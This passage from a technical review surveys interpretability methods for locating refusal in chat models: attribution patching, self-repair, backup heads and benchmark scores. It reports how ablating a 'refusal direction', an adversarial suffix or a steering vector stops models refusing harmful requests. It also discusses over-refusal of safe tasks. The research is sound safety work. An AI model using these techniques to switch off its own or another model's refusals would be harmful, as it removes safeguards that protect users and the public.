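With integrated gradients, a head's score depends on which activations move together. If one head moves from 6 to 0 while the other stays at 6, the sum never drops below 6. The slope is zero along the whole path, so the head scores zero however many points the experimenter uses. If both heads move together, the sum goes from 12 to 0. The slope is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so it averages 0.5 and each head scores 3. The two scores add up to the joint effect of 6.

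EAP-IG moves all the heads together, which is why it can find both of them here.

### OR-like and AND-like arrangements

These two heads form an OR-like arrangement, because either one is enough. They would be AND-like if the later layer counted only the signal above 6 units, because the refusal would then need both heads. If it counted half of the sum, the heads would contribute independently. In all three cases the logit difference is 4 on the harmful prompt and −2 on the harmless one, so the arrangements can't be distinguished by the replies alone. The table gives the size of each head's effect.

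| Arrangement | Remove one head from the harmful run | Insert one head into the harmless run | Integrated gradients, both heads moving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OR-like | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| AND-like | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Additive | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Integrated gradients along the joint path find both heads every time but can't show how the two combine. Exact patching in both directions does show this.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the comparison to classify edges. They build one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then label an edge AND-like if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR-like if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and additive if it appears in both. The method requires the two circuits to have about the same number of edges. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain additive edges that the denoising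 circuit lacks, and the method will wrongly label them AND-like.

The labels made sense in GPT-2 Small's circuit for identifying indirect objects, where OR-like edges into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND-like edges tended to come from heads with different functions.

ACDC removes edges one at a time, so it handles OR-like pairs slightly better than EAP. Once it has removed one of two redundant edges, the other becomes necessary and stays in the circuit. The search order determines which edge stays. EAP scores every edge in the intact model, so it misses both in the noising direction.

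Faithfulness doesn't reveal this kind of omission. In the worked example, a circuit with only one of the two heads still gives a logit difference of 4, so it is perfectly faithful. Chen and colleagues found that circuits built from both directions were about as faithful as those built from noising alone, but removing a circuit built from both directions from the model reduced task performance more. The gap was largest for EAP. A faithful circuit for refusal could therefore omit heads that would keep the model refusing if the circuit failed.

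### The Hydra effect

In the worked example, each head sends the same signal whatever happens to the other, but in real models later components often change their output after an experimenter removes an earlier one. Researchers call this self-repair. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that do this in GPT-2 Small in 2022. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that self-repair also occurs in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model.

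They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is the change in that logit after an exact patch, which includes later layers' responses to the patch. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the patch should disrupt later layers too.

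To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effects of later layers. In their examples, a later attention layer added more to the answer's logit than before, and late MLP blocks, which normally push this logit down, pushed it down less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss.

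Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the full explanation.

Partial repair is less misleading than the complete redundancy in the worked example. If a head adds 6 to the logit difference and later layers restore 70% of the loss, patching the head still has an effect of 1.8. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that patching therefore usually still detects the original component. However, the component may rank below a head with an effect of 2 that later layers don't repair.

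### Where self-repair comes from

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary pretraining text and found self-repair in several model families. The amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation step. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose a logit is 10, of which one head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes everything else 2% larger. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they consider the figure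 rough. Replacing a head's output with zeros can change the vector's length by an especially large amount, which is another reason to patch with real activations.

Other repair comes from neurons in late MLP blocks that partly cancel what a head has added. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this repair, but they differ between prompts. In a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten that most strongly repaired a particular head on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

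It's debatable whether the exact patch is wrong in this case. The head's net contribution to the logit is 0.3, and researchers need that number to predict what removing the head will do. They need the direct effect of 1 to find out which head writes the signal.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is generally of this cancelling kind. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for just over half of the verdict. They then moved these neurons' activations in steps towards their values on the opposite statement. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches on after a failure should do nothing at first and then respond suddenly. Of those 68, 52 were already counteracting the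 main neurons before any change was made. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined.

If this account is right, it is good news for attribution patching, because a gradient can capture a proportional response but not a backup that has not switched on. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose 81 directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the sample may not represent all the components that can compensate. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) gives some evidence that both mechanisms can operate together. When its experiment removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one, the response of backup heads grew, while other heads that had been suppressing the copied answer almost stopped doing so.

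### Backups that both patching directions miss

A backup that stays inactive while the main component works is harder to find than either head in the worked example. Its activation on the harmful run contains no refusal signal, so neither noising nor denoising the backup has any effect. Moving the whole input may not help either. The harmful request fades along with the main component, so at no point on the path is the request harmful but the main component missing.

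*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a backup can have exactly the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component, in which case no score based only on these quantities can tell the two apart.

GPT-2 Small comes close to this situation on the indirect-object task. Three main heads help write the correct name, but removing all three lowers its logit advantage over the wrong name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

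To find backups, Gong and colleagues remove the known main heads and then ablate each remaining head in turn. They rank the heads by how much larger the effect of ablating them is than in the intact model. The table shows how often each method ranks a random backup head above a random non-backup head, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Score for finding backups |
| --- | --- |
| EAP-IG | 0.581 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
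| AtP* with GradDrop | 0.665 |
| Growth in ablation effect | 0.941 |

The researchers ran AtP* before and after removing the main heads and compared the scores. This gave a result of 0.938, almost as good as with exact ablations, so gradients were not the main problem. The result depended on knowing which heads to remove, since removing other groups of three heads that did similar damage gave an average of only 0.40. A search for backup refusal heads would therefore need a good list of the main ones first.

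### Redundancy inside an attention head

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem inside a single attention head. Suppose the head can attend to three words, and the first two each mark a request as harmful. Its attention weights on the three words are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values it can copy from them are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1.

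If a patch removes the first word's attention score, the softmax moves that word's weight to the second word. The weights become 0, 1 and 0, and the output is still 1. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. The output falls to 0 only if the patch removes both words' scores, which shifts attention to the third word.

The gradient shows why attribution patching misses it. Write *aⱼ* for the attention score of position *j*, *sⱼ* for its attention weight, and *gⱼ* for the slope of the model's output *z* with respect to that weight. A small increase in *aⱼ* raises *sⱼ* at the rate sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) and lowers each other weight *sₖ* at the rate sⱼsₖ. Multiplying each change by its slope and adding the results gives:

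∂z/∂aⱼ = gⱼsⱼ(1 − sⱼ) − Σₖ≠ⱼ gₖsₖsⱼ

The weights sum to 1, so 1 − sⱼ is the sum of all the other weights. Substituting this gives a simpler form:

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

If all positions with substantial weight contribute equally, the differences gⱼ − gₖ between them are zero. Only positions with very small weights remain in the sum, so the gradient is close to zero. For the first word in the example, it is:

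0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0

This happens even though the slope with respect to the attention weight itself is 1. The softmax is also not saturated, as it would be with a nearly certain attention weight, because it responds most strongly at a weight of 0.5. AtP* also gives zero if the patch changes only the first word's key, because the exact changes in the weights, −0.5 and +0.5, cancel.

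Attribution patching can also miss a cause that exact patching would find. An earlier component might raise both scores, so patching it removes both and changes the output. But its gradient passes through the same two near-zero terms, so attribution patching may still rate it as unimportant.

Edin and colleagues found attention self-repair in every input they checked. The average number of occurrences per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 across models and datasets, but these counts depend on the thresholds they chose.

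### How GIM changes backpropagation

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), keeps EAP's formula and makes three changes to the backward pass. It needs about as much compute as EAP.

**Softmax temperature.** GIM divides the attention scores by 2 and recomputes the softmax before calculating its gradient. This flattens the weights, so positions with different values have more influence. A real softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a realistic example has weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Flattening changes them to about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, which raises the first word's gradient from 0.010 to 0.042. The researchers found this change by experiment, looking for a gradient that approximates the effect of removing several scores together.

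GIM treats the length in each normalisation step as a constant, as Nanda had proposed for attribution patching. The score therefore leaves out the growth in other components' contributions that normally occurs when one component is removed.

Attention multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the same residual stream. Suppose the input is 3, the query is 4 times the input and the key is 5 times the input. The product is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting the input to 0 lowers it by 180. The gradient is 4 × 15 + 5 × 12 = 120, which gives an estimate of 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true change. GIM corrects this by halving the gradient, and does the same where attention weights multiply values and where MLP blocks multiply two signals. Halving overcorrects if a component affects only one side of the product. If only the query goes to zero, the ordinary estimate is already correct at 180, and GIM gives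 90.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods like these on the same tasks. Its circuit track uses four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are completing indirect-object sentences, adding and subtracting small numbers, choosing an object's colour from four options, and answering multiple-choice science questions. All have short answers, and none involves refusal.

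For each method, the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and measures their faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is a logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with every component patched. One score, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so higher is better. The other, the circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. The averages over 11 combinations of model and task are:

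| Method | CPR | CMD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Random scores | 0.27 | 0.72 |

GIM had the highest CPR of these methods on every combination, but its CMD was no better than EAP-IG's. A CPR of 2.13 means that GIM's circuits favour the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, which is possible because they leave out components that oppose it. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM better distinguishes helpful components from opposing ones. They also object that CMD penalises a method for correctly finding strong opposing components. For refusal, a high CPR would show that a method finds the components that promote refusal, but not that its circuits reproduce the balance between those components and the ones that promote compliance.

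The softmax change may account for only a small part of GIM's advantage. The researchers tested the three changes separately on a related problem, ranking input tokens by how much they matter to an answer. For Llama-3.2 1B on yes/no questions, removing the tokens that GIM ranked highest lowered the output by 69% on average. The drop shrank to 36% without frozen normalisation and 45% without halving, but only to 68% without the softmax change. The softmax change mattered more in some other cases, including Qwen-2.5 3B on hate speech, where leaving it out reduced the drop from 63% to 50%.

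The benchmark also includes exact patching of single edges, which did not always produce the best circuits. On the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, exact patching had a CMD of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues point out that testing edges separately may not predict what happens when many change together. They also used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of redundancy.

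Later entries improved on EAP-IG by combining methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging the scores of three EAP variants and a learned edge mask raised the CPR on GPT-2's indirect-object task from 1.85 to 2.43. Edin and colleagues compared a similar ensemble with GIM on the benchmark's public test set, where the ensemble scored 2.23 on this task and GIM scored 2.24.

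GIM's estimates are useful only if a researcher wants the joint effect. Edin and colleagues assume that a patch affects all the interacting attention scores, but acknowledge that this may be false for some inputs and patches. When a patch affects only one score, GIM can overstate the patch's effect. This may partly explain why GIM did worse than plain attribution patching when Zhang and Wang compared both with exact patches of single components.

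## Exact patching and direct measurement of refusal in chat models

Experiments that change a chat model's activity directly are the natural way to check a gradient-based map of refusal. These experiments are fewer and smaller than one might expect.

### Six heads in Llama-2-7b-chat

In *Refusal mechanisms*, Arditi and Obeso (2023) studied Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests of the form "Tell me how to make a pie", changing only the object. They measured refusal by the logit difference between "Sorry" and "Sure", which separated the two sets cleanly.

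They began with denoising patches to the residual stream, at one layer and one token position at a time. The score rose when they patched the object's position in the early layers or the last position in the late layers. Neither result is surprising, because the early patch in effect changes "pie" to "bomb" before the model has done much with either word, and the late patch replaces the output the model is about to give.

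The third region, which was less expected, was in layers 5 to 15, at an opening bracket in the marker that ends the user's message. A bracket has nothing to do with pies or bombs, so the model must have moved some information there from earlier in the prompt.

To see what the information was, Arditi and Obeso patched the bracket's position at layer 9 and let the model write a full reply. The model refused to explain how to make a pie "or any other harmful or illegal item". The reply was still about a pie, so the patch had carried over the other request's harmfulness but not its topic. The researchers took this as a sign that the model represents a task separately from whether the task is harmful.

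Most of the signal at the bracket came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10. When the researchers patched these heads one at a time, six had effects above their threshold. When they patched all six together, the model offered to help with the pie but warned against illegal ingredients and underage labour. It refused outright only when they doubled the heads' contributions. The researchers describe the six heads in their summary as sufficient to induce refusal, but in the example they give, patching the heads at normal strength produced a cautious offer of help.

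For each of the six heads, Arditi and Obeso also subtracted the average output to the residual stream on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. The six differences pointed in similar directions, so the researchers averaged them into one. Adding this direction at the bracket in layers 5 to 10 made the model refuse to explain how to make a smoothie, and subtracting it could suppress the refusal of a harmful request.

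A reader then asked whether suppressing the six heads would stop refusals. The researchers had tried patching in the heads' harmless outputs and ablating the heads, and the model still refused strongly both times. Arditi concluded that other pathways can trigger refusal without these heads. This fits an OR-like arrangement, which noising tends to miss, so an accurate gradient estimate of the noising effect might have ranked all six heads low. The model's replies alone don't settle this, because the interventions could have lowered the "Sorry" score without changing the reply.

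Subtracting the direction can work where removing the heads fails, because it cancels the signal in the residual stream whichever component wrote it.

These results all come from requests for dangerous objects in one prompt format. In preliminary tests with other formats, the researchers found similar results, and the same four heads appeared every time.

### From a circuit to a direction

Arditi and Obeso expected edge attribution patching to reveal a finer circuit. The larger team that continued the project described its attempts in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a forum post from April 2024 that previewed their paper. They used activation patching, path patching (which patches chosen connections) and attribution patching to look for important neurons and heads. This gave them "the rough outlines of a circuit", but they struggled to learn much about refusal from it.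 In a later comment, Nanda, who supervised the work, called the single direction "a fallback idea" that Arditi had developed from partial results.

The post doesn't include the circuit map, which makes the failure hard to interpret. The gradient estimates may have been wrong, or they may have been right about a mechanism with too many parts to understand. In a footnote, the team offered another explanation in hindsight but did not test it in the post. If fine-tuning mostly adjusts circuits that the base model already has, there may be no separate refusal circuit to find.

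The direction itself is simple to compute. The team ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream near the end of each prompt, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

Each layer gives a different candidate. The team compared the candidates on a separate set of harmful instructions and kept the one whose removal reduced refusal most. To remove the direction from an activation *x*, they scaled *r* to a length of 1, written r̂, and subtracted the part of *x* that lies along it:

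x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

In an invented example with two numbers per activation, the harmful average is (7, 1) and the harmless average is (4, −3), so *r* = (3, 4) and *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8). A particularly harmful request has the activation (10, 5). Its component along the direction is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10, and removing this leaves (4, −3), the same as the harmless average. Subtracting *r* once would leave (7, 1), which still has a component of 5 along the direction.

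Arditi gives a similar reason for why removal worked better than subtraction. Harmless prompts in the models he examined had a component near zero, so removal brings every harmful prompt to about the harmless level, however strong its signal was. But in *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, Tan measured a component of about 4 on harmless prompts and 11 on harmful ones in a small 18-layer chat model from Google. Setting the component to zero in that model pushes it well below its harmless value, which an activation patch would not do.

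The team tested necessity by removing the direction from every component's output, at every layer and token position. They tested sufficiency by adding the direction to harmless prompts at the layer where they had found it. In the forum post, they used 100 harmful instructions from ten categories and 128 harmless ones, and looked for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" in the replies. A separate classifier checked whether replies to the harmful instructions were harmful, because gibberish would also lack those phrases.

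Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They report that in every model, removing the refusal direction stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) replicated the removal experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 68% to 20%, a large reduction that still left more than a quarter of the refusals.

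This is probably the best-supported causal result about refusal, but it does little to locate it because the intervention acts on the whole network. Arditi mentions in a comment that removing the direction matters only within a narrow range of layers, but gives no figures. The team doesn't claim to know what the direction represents, and allows that it may be harm or danger rather than refusal. A single direction may also not fully explain refusal, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues from differences between types of refusal.

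### Which components write the direction

Once researchers have a direction, they can ask how much of it each component writes. Direct feature attribution answers this by projecting the component's output onto the direction:

direct contribution = r̂ · (component's output)

Together with the token embedding's contribution, these add up to the residual stream's component along the direction. One forward pass gives all of them, and saturation can't distort the method because it uses no gradient.

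Arditi and colleagues studied why an adversarial suffix, a string appended to a harmful request, can stop a model from refusing. They used direct feature attribution in Qwen 1.8B to select the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. With the suffix present, these heads wrote much less of the direction at the last token, and their attention shifted from the request to the suffix. The analysis covers one suffix in one model.

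A head can affect refusal without writing to the refusal direction itself. In the invented example, a head whose output is (2, 1) contributes 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 units along the refusal direction, and a head whose output is (−4, 3) contributes 0. Suppose the second head's output causes an MLP block in a later layer to add (3, 4) to the residual stream, which contributes 5 units. Patching the second head would then remove those 5 units, more than patching the first would. Direct feature attribution attributes all 5 units to the MLP block.

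Attribution patching can include such indirect routes. If the measure *m* is the component of a later layer's residual stream along r̂, its gradient with respect to an earlier component's output is:

∇m = r̂ + (effect through the layers in between)

Direct feature attribution keeps only r̂ and omits the second term, which is also the source of the gradient estimate's errors. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* builds on this idea, using the gradient of the refusal direction to look for its causes in early layers.

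Tan applied the projection to whole blocks in Gemma 2B, comparing harmful with harmless prompts. MLP blocks in layers 6 to 12 contributed much of the difference. Attention blocks contributed less, and those in layers 8, 11 and 12 reduced the difference. A ranking of heads alone, like the one for Qwen 1.8B, would have left out the MLP blocks, the main contributors in this model.

Some late MLP blocks also wrote to the refusal direction, but it's unclear whether any other component used their output. The direction barely overlaps with the output vector of any token (the largest cosine similarity is about 0.06), so other components must convert it into a refusal's wording. To find them, Tan projected each block's output onto the direction that raises the logit of "I", since refusals in this model often begin with "I cannot" or "I'm not".

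The early layers at first seemed to contribute most towards "I". Tan then noticed that "I" is a common first word for any sentence, so he subtracted the projection on harmless prompts. After this, the effect appeared mainly after layer 12. Attention blocks contributed a good deal towards "I", yet replacing all their outputs from layers 12 to 18 at the last token with their values on harmless prompts did not stop the refusals. Tan writes that he is confused by this conflict. Later MLP blocks may have compensated, or the attention blocks may have contributed more than was needed for refusal. A projection can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't change anything in the model.

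### Why patching one head rarely changes the reply

Maskey and colleagues tested individual attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They mainly studied over-refusal, in which a model declines a safe task because the text looks harmful, for example when a user asks for the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" Using pairs of prompts where the model refused only one, they replaced one head's output at the final token of the refused prompt with that head's output from the other prompt, and checked whether the model now complied.

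Patching a single head rarely changed whether the model refused. The three strongest heads, two in layer 29 and one in layer 30, each changed 3 of 49 over-refusals. Two more, in layers 25 and 27, changed 2 each. All the changes came from heads in late layers. On harmful requests, none of the 15 heads tested changed any of the ten refusals.

These counts are too close to rank the heads, since the first and fourth differ by a single reply. The zero is also weak evidence of no effect, because a head that could reverse a quarter of all harmful refusals would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time. Maskey and colleagues treat the results as a sign of distributed causes, not as precise effect sizes, and say that the experiments don't identify the responsible circuits.

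#### Many small contributions

Maskey and colleagues think that many heads in several layers jointly commit the model to refusing, so no single head is a bottleneck. Tan's results also suggest this. In Gemma 2B, patching one attention or MLP block at a time had little effect on his refusal score, but patching several blocks together had a large effect. This is stronger evidence than the head patches because each attention block in this model has eight heads and the score can measure partial effects.

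Tan also attributes the weak effects to self-repair. When he set the refusal component to zero at one layer, it grew back in later layers, and when he did this at layer 5, it returned almost to its original size. But the model normally builds up most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in layers 3 to 12. If the layers after the intervention work as usual, the component will grow back without any repair. Evidence of self-repair would be later layers writing more of the direction than in an undisturbed run.

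#### The wrong token position

A patch at the final token can't detect a head that acts earlier in the prompt. Tan mapped the effect of patching the residual stream in Gemma 2B, using prompts that differed in one word, such as "bomb" or "table". Up to about layer 6, patching had an effect only at that word. The effect then moved gradually to the last token, and after layer 12 it appeared only there. A search at the final token would also have missed the bracket in Llama-2-7b-chat.

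*Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) tested patches in late layers of Qwen3.5-VL-27B. Patching only the final position removed the refusal in four or five of seven cases, depending on the layer, while patching the last 22 positions removed it in all seven. One likely reason is that the model attends to the whole prompt as it generates each word of its reply, so unpatched positions can still influence the reply.

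However, the choice of position doesn't fully explain why no head in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed a reply. Maskey and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts were already clearly separated by layer 11 at the final token, the position they patched. The relevant information had therefore reached that position long before layer 25.

*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found important heads in much earlier layers. It studied reasoning models, which can write out their thinking before they answer. The researchers left the thinking section empty and looked for heads that attended strongly to it on harmful prompts. The most influential ones were concentrated in the lower layers, and removing them reduced refusal more than removing random heads did. This result is compatible with that of Maskey and colleagues because the methods differed. This experiment selected heads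 by where they attended and measured refusal with a probe, a classifier applied to the model's internal activity, while Maskey and colleagues counted changed replies.

#### A measure that is too coarse

Counting changed replies may be the biggest problem. In Gemma 2B, Tan set the refusal component at layer 10 to a series of values between 0 and 12. His refusal score rose roughly linearly, but the replies became clear refusals only at around 6. The component is normally about 11 for harmful prompts and about 4 for harmless ones.

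To change the reply to a harmful prompt, a patch would therefore have to lower the component from 11 to below 6, which is about 70% of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Patching a head responsible for 20% of the difference would lower it only to 9.6. A test that counts replies would always give this head a score of zero, even though the head is important.

The threshold would also explain why Maskey and colleagues changed a few over-refusals but no refusals of harmful requests, if over-refusals tend to start closer to the threshold. They did not measure how close each kind starts, and the numbers from Gemma 2B may not apply to a larger model. They found that steering the residual stream at layer 30 alone lowered over-refusal from 55% to about 18%, so the reply could evidently still be changed that late in the network, though not by changing one head at a time.

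With effects this small, the lack of changed replies is weak evidence about how widely refusal is spread. No replies would change if ten heads each supplied a tenth of the signal, or if two heads were redundant. Repeating the patches and measuring the logit difference would help to separate these cases, because it would show the small effect of each of the ten heads.

A continuous score can also be misleading. Tan found eight heads in the middle layers of Gemma 2B that attended from the last token to the harmful word. Patching all eight at once moved his refusal score 90% of the way to its value for harmless prompts, and the model complied with his three test requests. On a larger and more varied set of prompts, patching the same heads still shifted the score, but the model refused as often as before.

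## Heads, MLP blocks and edges located with gradients

Exact patching of single attention heads has mostly changed refusal too little to rank the heads. A few studies have used gradient attribution to look for the components responsible for refusal. They compare and measure different things, and this affects which components they find.

### Heads and MLP blocks in fine-tuned models

Nguyen and colleagues used three methods to train Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse. In one, the model learns to imitate example replies. Another adds written reasoning before each reply. In the third, preference optimisation, the model learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. The effects below come from their exact patches, on the scale where 1 is a full move to the harmless value. A negative effect means the patch strengthens refusal.

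In the Llama model trained by imitation, a head in layer 30 had the largest effect, at −0.33, so this head normally works against refusal. Its effect shrank to −0.20 in the model trained with reasoning, where the MLP block in layer 31 had an effect of +0.90. In Qwen3-8B, MLP blocks had the largest effects under all three training methods. After preference optimisation, for example, one MLP block had an effect of 0.48, compared with 0.19 for the strongest head.

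A search of heads alone would have missed most of this. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) gives similar evidence from exact patches. Replacing the MLP blocks' outputs on harmless prompts with those from harmful prompts generally strengthened refusal, and the reverse weakened it. The patches also changed how much refusal signal the blocks added, especially in later layers. Earlier components may still determine whether the model refuses, with late MLP blocks acting on the result.

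The results for Gemma 2 9B are harder to interpret. After imitation training or preference optimisation, every component tested had an effect between 0.24 and 0.47. Effects this large suggest that refusal needs many components at once, or that almost any patch disturbs these models. Nguyen and colleagues call this redundant encoding, but if the components could replace one another, patching any one of them should do almost nothing. The rankings were also unstable when the researchers resampled the prompts, with rank correlations of only 0.45 and 0.39, compared with 0.93 for the Gemma model trained with reasoning.

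In the models trained with reasoning, many attribution scores had the opposite sign to the exact effects. The researchers think this is because training changed how MLP blocks interact with refusal. Another possible explanation is that the gradient poorly approximated the effects of patches of this size.

### Following an added vector to the output

Steering means adding a vector, such as the refusal direction, to the residual stream, or subtracting it, to change a model's replies. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used EAP-IG to find the connections that carry such a vector's effect to the output. They studied the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B, adding the vector at a layer near the middle of each.

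Most attribution studies compare a harmful prompt with a harmless one. Here both runs use the same prompt and differ only in that one has the vector added at every token position. This removes incidental differences between prompts, such as topic.

The researchers also measured later tokens, not only the first. Suppose steering makes a model answer a question about baking with "I cannot help with that". They feed this reply to the model with and without the steering vector and note which token each run predicts at every position. Directly after the question, the steered run predicts "I" and the unsteered run predicts "To", so the measure is the logit of "I" minus the logit of "To". After "I cannot help", both runs may predict "with", and the method skips positions where the predictions match. It averages the scores over the remaining positions and over all replies.

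The integration path is a growing steering strength. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the score is

(steered output of u − unsteered output of u) · (average gradient of m with respect to v's input)

The gradients are taken at ten steering strengths, from 5% to 95% of the full vector in steps of 10 percentage points. This follows the change that steering makes, although every later component also changes as the strength increases, as in any use of EAP-IG.

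Averaging over replies can give refusals little weight. Cheng and colleagues used harmless and harmful prompts, each with its steered and unsteered replies. Llama 3.2 3B refuses briefly, so refusals supplied only about 1,600 of its 16,000 token positions. If every position counts equally, the scores mostly reflect text in which the model complies. Late in such a reply, the two runs may give different predictions for a word that has little to do with refusing, and the measure includes that difference too. The imbalance may not matter much, because circuits built from just one of the four kinds of reply were often about as faithful as those built from all four.

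To test a circuit, the researchers steered the model while holding every edge outside the circuit at its unsteered value. The table shows how many edges recovered 85% of the steering effect on the logit difference.

| Model | Edges from the steering layer onward | Edges needed | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

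They then reversed the test, holding the circuit at its unsteered values and letting all the other edges respond. This recovered almost none of the effect. If the circuit had left out redundant edges that could carry the effect alone, this test would have revealed them. Random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

The researchers repeated the analysis in Gemma and Llama with two vectors that they had trained rather than computed from average activations. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, but their circuits were very similar. About 90% of the edges in a smaller circuit from one vector were also in a larger circuit from another. The overlap expected by chance was below 15%, because even the largest circuits compared contained less than 15% of all edges. A circuit found with one vector also recovered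 most of another vector's effect.

This overlap may not be specific to refusal. Cheng and colleagues added all the vectors at the same layer and did not test a vector for an unrelated behaviour. Some of the shared edges may carry the effect of any strong vector added at that layer.

### Where heads attend and what they copy

Cheng and colleagues found that almost none of the strongest edges entered queries or keys, which determine where a head attends. They conclude that steering affects attention mainly through the values, which determine what the head copies.

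The table compares all possible edges with those in the circuits and with the strongest edges (the top 100 in Gemma, 1,000 in Llama and 1,500 in Qwen).

| Edges entering | Model | All edges | Circuit | Strongest edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries or keys | Gemma 2 2B | 69% | 10% | 0% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 78% | 44% | 8% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 81% | 44% | 6% |
| Values | Gemma 2 2B | 23% | 37% | 16% |
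| | Llama 3.2 3B | 19% | 34% | 32% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 16% | 29% | 24% |

The finding is less clear for the full circuits of Llama and Qwen, where queries alone receive 35% to 37% of the edges. There are thousands of these edges, each with a small score.

#### Could the gradients be hiding something?

An edge into a head's query or key affects the output only through that head's attention softmax, where saturation and attention self-repair can both bring the gradient close to zero. Edges into values bypass that softmax, so EAP-IG may systematically favour them.

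Integrated gradients should help with saturation if the vector moves the attention weights through the steep part of the softmax as it grows, but they don't remove the cancellation between positions that contribute equally. The low scores alone are therefore weak evidence that queries and keys matter little.

The design of the experiment also helps explain why keys mattered little. The vector is the same at every position, so it directly shifts every key in nearly the same way. Suppose a head's attention scores for two positions are 2 and 0, which gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the vector adds 3 to both scores, they become 5 and 3, and the weights stay the same. The cancellation is inexact because normalisation divides each position's vector by its own length. In an ordinary refusal, the signal may be concentrated at particular positions, as it was at the bracket in Llama-2-7b-chat, and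 then the keys could matter a great deal.

#### Freezing the attention weights

Cheng and colleagues also tested the finding without gradients. For each new token, they ran the unsteered model on the text so far and stored its attention weights. They then ran the steered model with those weights fixed in every head to choose the token. Steering could still change what heads copied, but it could not directly change where they attended.

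For comparison, they blocked the vector's effect on other parts of the model. The losses below are percentage-point changes in how often steering had the intended effect, across three models and two sets of 100 prompts.

| Effect of steering that was blocked | Average loss | Range |
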